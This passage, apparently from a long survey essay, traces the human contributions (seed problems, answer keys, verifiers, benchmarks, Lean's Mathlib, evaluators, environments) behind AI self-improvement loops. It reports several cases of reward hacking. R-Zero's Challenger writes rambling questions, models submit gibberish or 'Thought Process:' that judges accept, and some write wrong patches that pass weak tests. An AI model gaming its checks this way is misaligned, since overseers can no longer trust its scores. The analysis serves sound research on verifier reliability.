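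Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, suggest why the average falls and argue that the falling average hides real gains. RLVR often draws eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model would almost certainly find a right answer in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still narrows the range of answers the model gives.

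Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 265 test problems in all 256 attempts at each. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it could originally solve.

The 70 newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new abilities than they look. Most were solved only once in 256 attempts, and only three were solved five or more times, the level at which Chen and colleagues consider chance unlikely. If the success rate on a problem stays at 1 in 256, there is a 37 percent chance of no correct answers in one round of 256 attempts and a 63 percent chance of at least one in the next. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the lost problems initially had at least five correct answers.

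Their other experiment is more persuasive. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult tests. But the model may already have been able to solve many of those problems. A model with a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will still fail all eight attempts 87 percent of the time.

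Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of training depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that chained the operations together, even with 64 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, solved 48 percent. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which was enough for it to begin improving.

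One hundred examples of chained operations brought the pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the stuck models, to 6 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45 percent. Pass@64 also rose, from 18 to 48 percent, so the training had widened the set of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. These are toy tasks, but they show that 100 examples from a designer can determine whether a loop produces a large gain or none.

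The starting model also matters in studies of more realistic mathematics. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school problems. When the model first learned from example solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled all of its models' training data and found that reinforcement learning reliably carried skills into a new context only if earlier training had included a little of that context.

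Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true because the two papers measured different things.

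The 2026 results favour a position between the two camps. RLVR can teach a model to combine skills in ways it almost never managed before, but it needs some successes to build on, and standard training focuses mostly on problems the model can already solve.

### Human input or background

The text that the starting model learned from is a human input because it affects the result, even though the people who wrote it did not have the self-improvement loop in mind. Lisp was a human input to AM in the same way.

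There is still a reasonable case for treating the text as background. Qu takes the starting model as given and asks what training can do from there. Similarly, we credit mathematicians with their proofs without discounting for their schooling. Anyone can download Qwen or Llama, and if two teams begin with the same model, its training text can't explain why one team's loop works better.

Treating the starting model as a given is fair when comparing loops that share it, but much less fair when claiming that a system taught itself or that a method will work elsewhere. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards the model's own most common answers. Both worked on Qwen models and often failed on others. The choice of Qwen was therefore part of each method, whether or not the designers saw it that way.

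It is also hard to treat the text as mere background when outsiders can't inspect it. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that the leading open RLVR experiments start from models with undisclosed training data. The Olmo team published its own data and removed overlapping problems from the reinforcement learning set so that others could study what the loop adds.

Loops that don't change the model's weights need different versions of the same tests. For autoresearch, someone could swap the model that proposes the edits, or keep edits at random instead of by score. They could also ask the model for 700 edits to the original file without showing it any results, then combine the ones that help. If the combined file scored as well as the loop's final file, the feedback would have added little to what the model had already learned from other people's work.

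## Who wrote the problems and the seed examples

A loop also needs problems to practise on. Many loops now write most of their own, and some of their designers describe them as using no data. To check such a description, take one problem from the last set that the loop trained on and trace it backwards with five questions:

1. Who wrote the problem? If a model did, what instructions and examples did it have in front of it?
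2. Who supplied the answer?
3. Who wrote the rule that let this problem through and rejected others?
4. Who decided how hard it should be?
5. How many problems remained after filtering, and what kinds had disappeared?

Often a person wrote a problem's question and a program wrote its answer, or the reverse. Filtering deserves as much attention as writing, because a designer who keeps one in ten generated problems greatly influences the training set without writing any of it.

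### Two recipes from 2022

Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions on examples that the model had generated. People wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an example answer. At every step, GPT-3 was given eight tasks, six from the human set and two that it had generated earlier, and continued the list. A filter dropped any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one. The process produced about 52,000 instructions, roughly 300 for each seed task.

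The process relied on the seeds throughout, and people had written six of the eight examples in every prompt even at the end. It was also easier to generate varied tasks than correct ones. When one of the designers checked 200 of the generated tasks, 92 percent of the instructions made sense, but only 54 percent of the tasks had an instruction, input and answer that were all valid.

STaR, from the same year, used existing problems and had the model generate the reasoning. Its method is to sample explanations from the model, keep those that reach the correct answer, train on them and repeat. Chen and colleagues call this method the backbone of later work on self-training. In STaR's best-known experiment, the questions and the answer key came from an existing set of nearly 10,000 commonsense questions, and people wrote ten worked explanations to show the format. When the model got a question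 wrong, STaR gave it the correct answer and prompted it for an explanation that led there. The model wrote almost all of the text it trained on, but STaR used the answer key to select that text.

### What "pure reinforcement learning" left out

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to a model that had only learned to predict text. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, researchers at the time usually gave a model both the correct answer and the steps towards it. R1-Zero's training left out the steps but still required the answers, and somebody had to write the questions.

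The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the reasoning problems:

| Subject | Problems | Origin | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exams and competitions, from regional contests to international olympiads | Matching a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes by one count | Competition-style tasks, and faults reported in real software projects | Passing tests |
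| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry | Choosing the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain-teasers from the web, and puzzles generated by programs | An automatic check |

The total is 80,000 to 88,000 problems. People wrote most of them and set their difficulty, usually as examiners or contest organisers who were not thinking about training a model. DeepSeek chose problems that a program could mark. It left out mathematical proofs altogether because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct, so R1-Zero practised on mathematics problems whose answer is a number or a formula.

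Even where a model helped write the tests, DeepSeek relied on people's work to choose which ones to keep. It had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests for 7,655 programming problems from two contest websites, which had not published their original tests. It then ran old submissions from thousands of programmers against the candidates. DeepSeek rejected any test that contradicted a correct submission, and chose the final tests for their ability to catch incorrect submissions.

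R1 had more human help. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had annotators rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model used those as examples to rewrite more solutions, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1 first on this material and later on about 800,000 further examples. About 600,000 of those were reasoning examples that an intermediate version of the model had produced and that had passed a check. DeepSeek also trained R1 on 66,000 general questions, with rewards from models trained on ranked answers.

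Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on a mathematics test and R1 scored 79.8 percent, so the extra human work can't have mattered much to that score. That work was mainly meant to make the reasoning pleasant to read. The supplement warns that the vivid first-person thinking in R1's answers reflects DeepSeek's engineering and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence. The word "pure" fairly describes how R1-Zero learned to reason, because nobody showed it worked solutions during that training, but not the inputs, which included tens of thousands of human questions with answers attached.

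### AlphaProof's translated problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, could train on the proofs that DeepSeek had to leave out. It works in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so no one has to supply solutions. But very few mathematics problems are written in Lean.

DeepMind collected about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language and trained a version of its Gemini model to translate them into formal statements. Since one problem can have many translations, this produced about 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the attempts that succeeded. A mistranslation did little harm, because even if the translator dropped a condition and produced a different, perhaps false, problem, proving or disproving it was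 still valid practice. R1-Zero, by contrast, would have been rewarded for wrong reasoning if a reference answer had been wrong.

A machine wrote the 80 million Lean statements, but their subject matter and much of their difficulty came from the original million problems. People had also written the library of Lean proofs that AlphaProof learned from before it began practising, and they translated the olympiad problems by hand for the contest. For the hardest of those problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on them for up to three days. This is closer to setting its own exercises, though each set of variants began from one human-written problem.

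### Absolute Zero: problems made of code

People can write only so many good problems. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) lists reliance on finite, human-generated data as one of three ways people limit what AI systems can do. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a remedy, a single model that sets and solves its own problems.

Every problem consists of a short program, an input and the output. The model sees two of the three and has to work out the missing one. Predicting the output is deduction, finding an input that gives the output is abduction, and writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs is induction. A round goes as follows:

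1. The model looks at some earlier problems and writes a new program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes several inputs and a short description.
2. Python runs the program. The loop rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output completes the problem.
3. The model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each attempt.
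4. A correct attempt earns 1. The model also earns a reward for having set the problem: nothing if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and otherwise 1 minus the share that succeeded.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles, and valid new problems join the store of examples.

The only seed was a program that returns whatever it receives, and Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it.

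The best 7-billion-parameter version, trained from the programming model Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average for code and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although this training used only coding tasks. Zhao and colleagues point out that its combined average is 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which was trained on 57,000 problems supplied by people.

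However, that rival started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, not the programming version. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary version, it scored 46.8, below the rival's 48.6. Among models that started from the programming version, Absolute Zero easily beat those trained on human problems, the best of which scored 44.3. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while training on human mathematics problems gained 4.5. Whether self-written or human problems worked better therefore depended on the starting model.

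The ablations, all from the ordinary Qwen model, help to divide the credit within the loop. Without any training, that model scored 39.8.

| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 46.8 |
| The model sets problems but gets no training in setting them | 45.4 |
| No earlier problems shown as examples | 43.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3 |

Learning to set better problems, the part that most resembles self-improvement, accounts for 1.4 of the 7 points. Zhao and colleagues' choice to use three problem types instead of one accounts for 3.5. They also wrote the prompts, the list of forbidden packages and the reward for difficulty. Every answer came from Python, which other people wrote. "Zero data" is accurate if data means a collection of questions and answers.

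### R-Zero: problems with a vote for an answer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of one starting model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Python can't supply the answer to a question written in words, so *R-Zero* determines the answer by a vote.

1. The Challenger writes a question, and the Solver answers it ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half of them agree. Questions that resemble others in the same batch lose some of their reward.
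2. After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The Solver trains on the questions that remain and earns 1 for each answer that matches the vote.
4. The Challenger then trains against the improved Solver, and the cycle repeats.

Huang and colleagues aimed for a success rate of one half because a model learns little from a question it always or never gets right. If the success rate is p, the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = ½, and they cite theoretical work that ties the potential for learning to this variance. Absolute Zero's rule gives 0.9 to a problem that the model solves in one attempt out of ten, while R-Zero's formula gives it 0.2. Both systems set their own problems, but their designers decided what makes a problem good, and they chose different criteria.

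Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, compared with 45.0 when the Challenger was left untrained. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 48.6 to 53.7 with a trained Challenger and to 52.1 with an untrained one, so about two-thirds of its gain came from questions that the model could already write.

Much of the improvement depended on rules that people added. Without the penalty for repetition, the smaller model lost about half of its gain in mathematics. Without the three-to-seven filter, its average on general reasoning tests was 26.7, barely above its 26.3 before training. The filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard. It also removes many badly posed questions, because the Solver tends to give inconsistent answers to them.

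The prompt is another human input. It instructs the Challenger to act as an expert writer of competition problems, draw on listed fields of mathematics, and write questions that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. When Huang and colleagues removed the prompt's restriction to mathematics, the smaller model did about as well in mathematics as before, and the larger one did slightly better.

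One of R-Zero's designers said in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* that such an AI is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data". The weak point in that claim is that R-Zero trains on the Solver's own most common answer to each question. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to mark 200 questions from each round. The most common answer was right for 79 percent of them in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. When they used Google's Gemini on another sample, the figure was 71 percent after the first round and 49 percent after the third. Both models can make marking errors, but both sets of results show a steep fall. As the questions get harder, the Solver's most common answer is more often wrong, and training then reinforces the mistake.

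In the fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score dropped from 49.1 to 46.5. Wrong answers may not be the main cause. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when about 71 percent of its voted answers were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also narrows what it produces.

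### Whether generated problems lose variety

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the narrowing directly by rerunning R-Zero and tracking how varied the wording of its questions was. The index of variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and a longer text contains more different pairs of words. The questions did get harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to their length. This is reward hacking by the Challenger, whose reward formula measures disagreement among answers and doesn't distinguish deep questions from rambling ones.

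A Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, shows the same problem on a small scale. A model learned to propose number problems for another to solve, and soon proposed only one hard kind. The solver's accuracy averaged 40.5 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for the same method without the learned proposer. A stronger reward for variety raised accuracy to about 51 percent, which was no better than choosing problems at random.

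Absolute Zero is less prone to wrong answers because it gets them by running Python, which stays correct however hard the problems become. But running one program does nothing to make the next one different. Zhao and colleagues show the model earlier problems and ask for something new, and leaving out those examples lowered performance by 3 points. Whether generated problems stay correct depends mostly on where the answers come from, and keeping the problems varied seems to take deliberate effort in every design so far.

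### What a small human share adds

Yu and colleagues' remedy, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's two roles and adds a small set of question-answer pairs from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 that other researchers had mined from the web. R-Few gives the Challenger zero to five of these pairs, chosen at random, before it writes a question. The Solver trains on both the human and the generated questions, but only on those it answers correctly 30 to 70 percent of the time.

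The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent of the human set (about 2,300 questions) | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent (about 11,600) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, questions generated from human documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, the whole human set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

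R-Few beat R-Zero with both models, and its questions kept a stable length and variety. But the human questions account for only part of the margin, because R-Few also introduced a warm-up stage for the Challenger and a new way of selecting questions by difficulty. Removing either one lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points. The comparison between 1 and 5 percent better isolates the effect of the human questions, since only their number changes. The additional 9,300 or so questions raised the smaller model's score by 0.8 points and the larger model's by 1.6.

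Human questions therefore still help, even in small numbers. With the smaller model, the whole human set clearly outperformed any mixture. With the larger one, a mixture containing 5 percent of the human set did slightly better than the whole set. This might mean that stronger models need fewer human problems, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

R-Zero's experiments support the same conclusion. Training the smaller model on a labelled set of human mathematics problems gave a score of 49.0, almost exactly what R-Zero achieved without them. Using R-Zero first and then the human problems gave 51.3, a larger gain than we would expect if generated problems were simply a substitute for human ones.

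The seed examples also influence what the model gets better at. When Yu and colleagues drew them from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, and mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects. The researchers present this as an advantage because developers can choose how a model improves. It also means that whoever picks the few thousand examples partly determines the result.

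### Where the human material went in 2026

SPICE, in the table above, uses no human-written questions. Its Challenger writes questions from documents, which also supply the answers, so the human contribution comes from the people who wrote the documents. Many later designs have done something similar.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) does something similar for agents that search for information. It uses no human-written training questions or answers, and relies on an external search environment to improve the agents. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains agents to use software tools "without any human-authored data", but each round starts from supplied descriptions of the domains to cover. The loop then removes duplicates, cross-checks the generated tasks and orders them by difficulty, so its designers made decisions that fall under at least three of the five questions above.

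Other successors address R-Zero's weaknesses. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where there is no single correct answer to vote on, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which starts from a pool of images, criticizes R-Zero's difficulty rule because it measures how confused the Solver is, and a confusing question is useless to an agent learning to use tools if tools wouldn't help answer it. The paper proposes a better reward for the Challenger, which is another human decision about what makes a problem worth setting.

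Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-play collapses unless designers control both what enters the training set and what ties the reward to reality. They also report that no one has established how little outside material is enough. R-Few's figure of 1 percent comes from only two models in one family, trained for about 100 steps, and a loop meant to run for much longer might need more.

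## Who wrote the checks that decide what counts as correct

An improvement loop can use a problem only if something can grade the attempts at it. Chen and colleagues describe every such loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. They rank these signals from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work, and report that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal is most reliable. Each type of signal depends on a different kind of human work.

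| Verifier | How it decides | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Compares the final answer with a key | The key, and rules for which forms count as equal |
| Unit tests | Run a program on chosen inputs | The inputs and the expected results |
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a formal proof | The checker, a library of earlier results and usually the statement to prove |
| Numerical evaluator | Computes a score from the output | The formula, the constraints and the precision of the check |
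| Rubric | Someone, usually a model, marks the output against a list of criteria | The criteria and their weights |
| Judge model | A language model gives a verdict | The instructions, and often labelled examples |

### What errors do to the reward

Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the verifier rejects correct answers at rate a and accepts wrong ones at rate b. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − a and a wrong one with probability b, so the mean reward is

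p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

The slope, 1 − a − b, is how much the mean reward rises per unit of real improvement in the model. If p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, correct answers contribute 0.27 and wrong ones 0.035, for a mean reward of 0.305. That is close to the true success rate only because the two errors nearly cancel, and about 11 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong. The slope is 0.85, so a real gain of 10 points raises the mean reward by 8.5 points.

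Harder problems make this worse. With the same verifier and p = 0.02, about 73 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong, which is a problem for any loop that keeps raising the difficulty.

RLVR usually compares each answer with the average of its batch, so the constant b drops out and the slope determines what the model learns. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived that a model improves if the slope is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In their analysis, errors that leave the slope positive only slow training. In their experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning reversed when the slope crossed zero, as predicted.

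That result assumes errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in an exact checker for sums of decimals. One version rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python that it couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the accurate checker. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model opened with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. Systematically rejecting correct answers mostly just delayed learning.

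Training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers. The rate of wrongly accepted answers, b, therefore depends on the model as well as the checker, and training can raise it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these answers, so someone has to audit a sample by other means.

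### Answer keys and rules for equality

Checkers that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14 percent of correct answers, and 22 percent on a harder set of problems. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

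In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of words in the answer, formatting or notation. The 38.5 percent can't be used as *a* in the formula, because it is a share of rejected answers, while *a* is a share of correct answers. In the worked example, where *a* is 0.1, only about 4 percent of rejected answers are correct.

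The choice of checker affects which answers count as correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answers in forms that were equivalent by construction, and the four checkers tested accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on forms it was meant to handle. A model would not normally write all of these variants, so the figures don't predict error rates in training.

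False rejections waste training problems. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker found no correct answer to half of the problems, while the true figure was 35 percent. The model could therefore learn nothing from about 15 percent of the problems, even though it had answered them correctly at least once. Huang and colleagues had a small language model re-examine the rejected answers, which raised the trained model's average score from 55.0 to 57.3. They then trained the small model for marking. It did better on a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of rewards, because after about 450 steps the model in training began to submit a single bracket or a string of gibberish, which the small model accepted as correct.

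### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming tasks based on faults that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model's fix passes if it satisfies the tests that accompanied the original fix. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, and other solutions that work often fail them. In one task, users had complained that a setting had no effect. The test requires a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion that isn't given to the model.

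OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI worked with 93 developers and had three of them label each of 1,699 tasks. A serious objection from one developer was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent in total. It kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

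The first review of SWE-bench Verified missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that the makers of SWE-bench Pro's second version spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks.

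Most of these faults make models look worse than they are, but weak tests make them look better. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the procedure runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated stronger tests, which rejected 19.78 percent of the patches that had passed and cut the top score from 78.80 to 62.20 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI, however, describes the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low".

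Estimates of how often tests accept wrong code depend on how hard someone looks for wrong code that passes. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, it succeeded on 22.4 percent of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8 percent.

A deliberate attack gives an upper range for how much wrong work can pass the checks, so the rate in ordinary training data is more relevant to a loop. Rajan took 873 patches used to train an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests, and compared them with the official fixes. Of these, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the task described, and a reviewing model classified 6.9 percent as actually wrong. Other model reviews put that figure between 6.4 and 10.5 percent, and no person checked the labels. The 11 percent in the worked example is the same kind of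 quantity.

Weak tests may do little damage to training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 tasks twice, once with about three tests per task and once with about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but the model already wrote such programs before training and did not write more of them during training. The result covers only 400 steps and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Even so, it is a good reason not to measure improvement by the rise in training reward.

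### Lean, Mathlib and the right statement

Most proofs in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used, rely on a shared library of definitions and proofs called Mathlib, and hardly any start from the axioms. Hundreds of people have written and reviewed Mathlib since 2017, many of them mathematicians and students working as volunteers. A company that trains a model with Lean uses years of this work but may not mention it in its own list of human inputs.

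The mathematics that volunteers have added to Mathlib also limits what a loop can verify. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaProof to turn another model's written proof into Lean. This worked only when Mathlib already contained every step the proof needed. A related proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

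Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the intended problem. If a translator mistakenly describes a number as both greater than 2 and less than 1, Lean will accept a proof that the number has any property, because no such number exists. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that listed 4,833 possible defects, from trivially true statements to statements that nobody could prove. The auditors confirmed 398 of them mechanically.

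Mistranslations did little harm in AlphaProof's practice, but they matter much more when someone announces that a system has solved a particular problem. In that case, a person still has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original.

### Evaluators for 67 problems

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, has a language model alter the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally writes. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. People usually needed a few hours at most to prepare a problem, but the decisions they made while doing so affected what AlphaEvolve found.

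In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The team scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting how many touched, because the count doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together without meeting. Scoring distances rewarded partial progress and worked better and faster. For some problems, the team had to design an evaluator that would not draw the search towards trivial solutions. When they wanted a construction that worked for every prime number, they averaged the score over many large primes. They also showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small cases, which encouraged more general ideas.

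AlphaEvolve also found loopholes. Some problems require a function never to be negative, and a program that checks this at a finite number of points can miss negative values between them. Other loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models in the set-up. Designers of training environments face the same problem on a larger scale, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run.

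Expert advice sometimes made a large difference to the result. One problem was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set in a grid of q × q points. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain all the other points on some line through it. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 94,000 points instead of a million. The team then told it that the better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known size.

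The hint gave AlphaEvolve a single fact, which nobody would have known if the problem had been open. AlphaEvolve could not have got this fact from its evaluator, which compares candidates with one another and doesn't show how much better a solution could be.

Georgiev and colleagues also say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. This is a judgement from experience, and it doesn't measure what share of the results to credit to the experts. The division of work is easier to see for Nikodym sets in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated set, and the mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and obtained a better one that beat the previous record.

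### When models write or apply the checks

Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so designers often write a rubric and have a judge model decide which criteria a response meets. The judge can misapply the criteria, or the criteria can leave out something important. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which both happened. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the responses had not met grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. But judges that did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts, so a better judge had not made up for a poor rubric.

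Judge models can also do worse than simple rules where rules are available. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a slope of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a slope of 0.50. A model trained against a judge may also learn to exploit its errors. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, a judge tended to approve responses that opened like a piece of reasoning, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became only "Thought Process:". Judges also make similar mistakes, so nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

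Models can write useful tests if something reliable checks the tests. Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong patches, but the correct fix failed 61.9 percent of them. A judge model labeled seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. Rajan then kept a test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. With this rule, the system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training dataset. The official fix determined which of the model's tests to trust, much as old contest submissions did for DeepSeek.

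Occasional checks may not be enough during training. In the experiments with planted errors, consulting an accurate checker every ten steps kept the model from levelling off early, but preventing collapse required consulting it every two steps. Even then, the model kept producing the behaviour that the faulty checker rewarded.

Models can also help people audit verifiers. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated them and marked 200 as broken, while engineers who reviewed the same tasks marked 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent. The engineers may have been too strict. If they were right, the agents most often missed the kind of fault that makes a self-improvement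 loop look better than it is.

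## The work of building training environments

A model needs only questions and an answer key to practise arithmetic, but to practise repairing software or filing an expense report, it needs files to change, tools to change them with and a setting in which its actions have effects. Someone has to build all this before the first attempt, and design it so that thousands of attempts can begin from the same point.

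### One coding environment, part by part

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, give an unusually detailed account of the labour involved. They took 128 popular Python projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, planted bugs in them, and trained a model on another model's successful repairs. Each environment has these parts:

| Part | Who or what made it | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
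| Files: the project's code | The project's developers | Not counted |
| Installation: steps that get the project and its tests running | An agent tried for up to 100 steps, and a person picked out the steps that worked | About 7 minutes of a person's time per project |
| Starting state: the project with a bug in it | A language model or a simple program | $1,000 for all the bugs |
| Task text: a bug report | A language model that saw the bug, a failing test and the test output | About 2.5 cents each |
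| Tools: commands for editing files and running programs | Researchers, for an earlier project | Not counted |
| Reset: a stored copy of the installed project | Standard software | One copy per project |
| Limits: 75 steps and $2 per attempt | The researchers | Not counted |
| Scoring: the project's own tests, and a program that reads their results | The developers wrote the tests, and a researcher wrote the program | About 1 minute per project |

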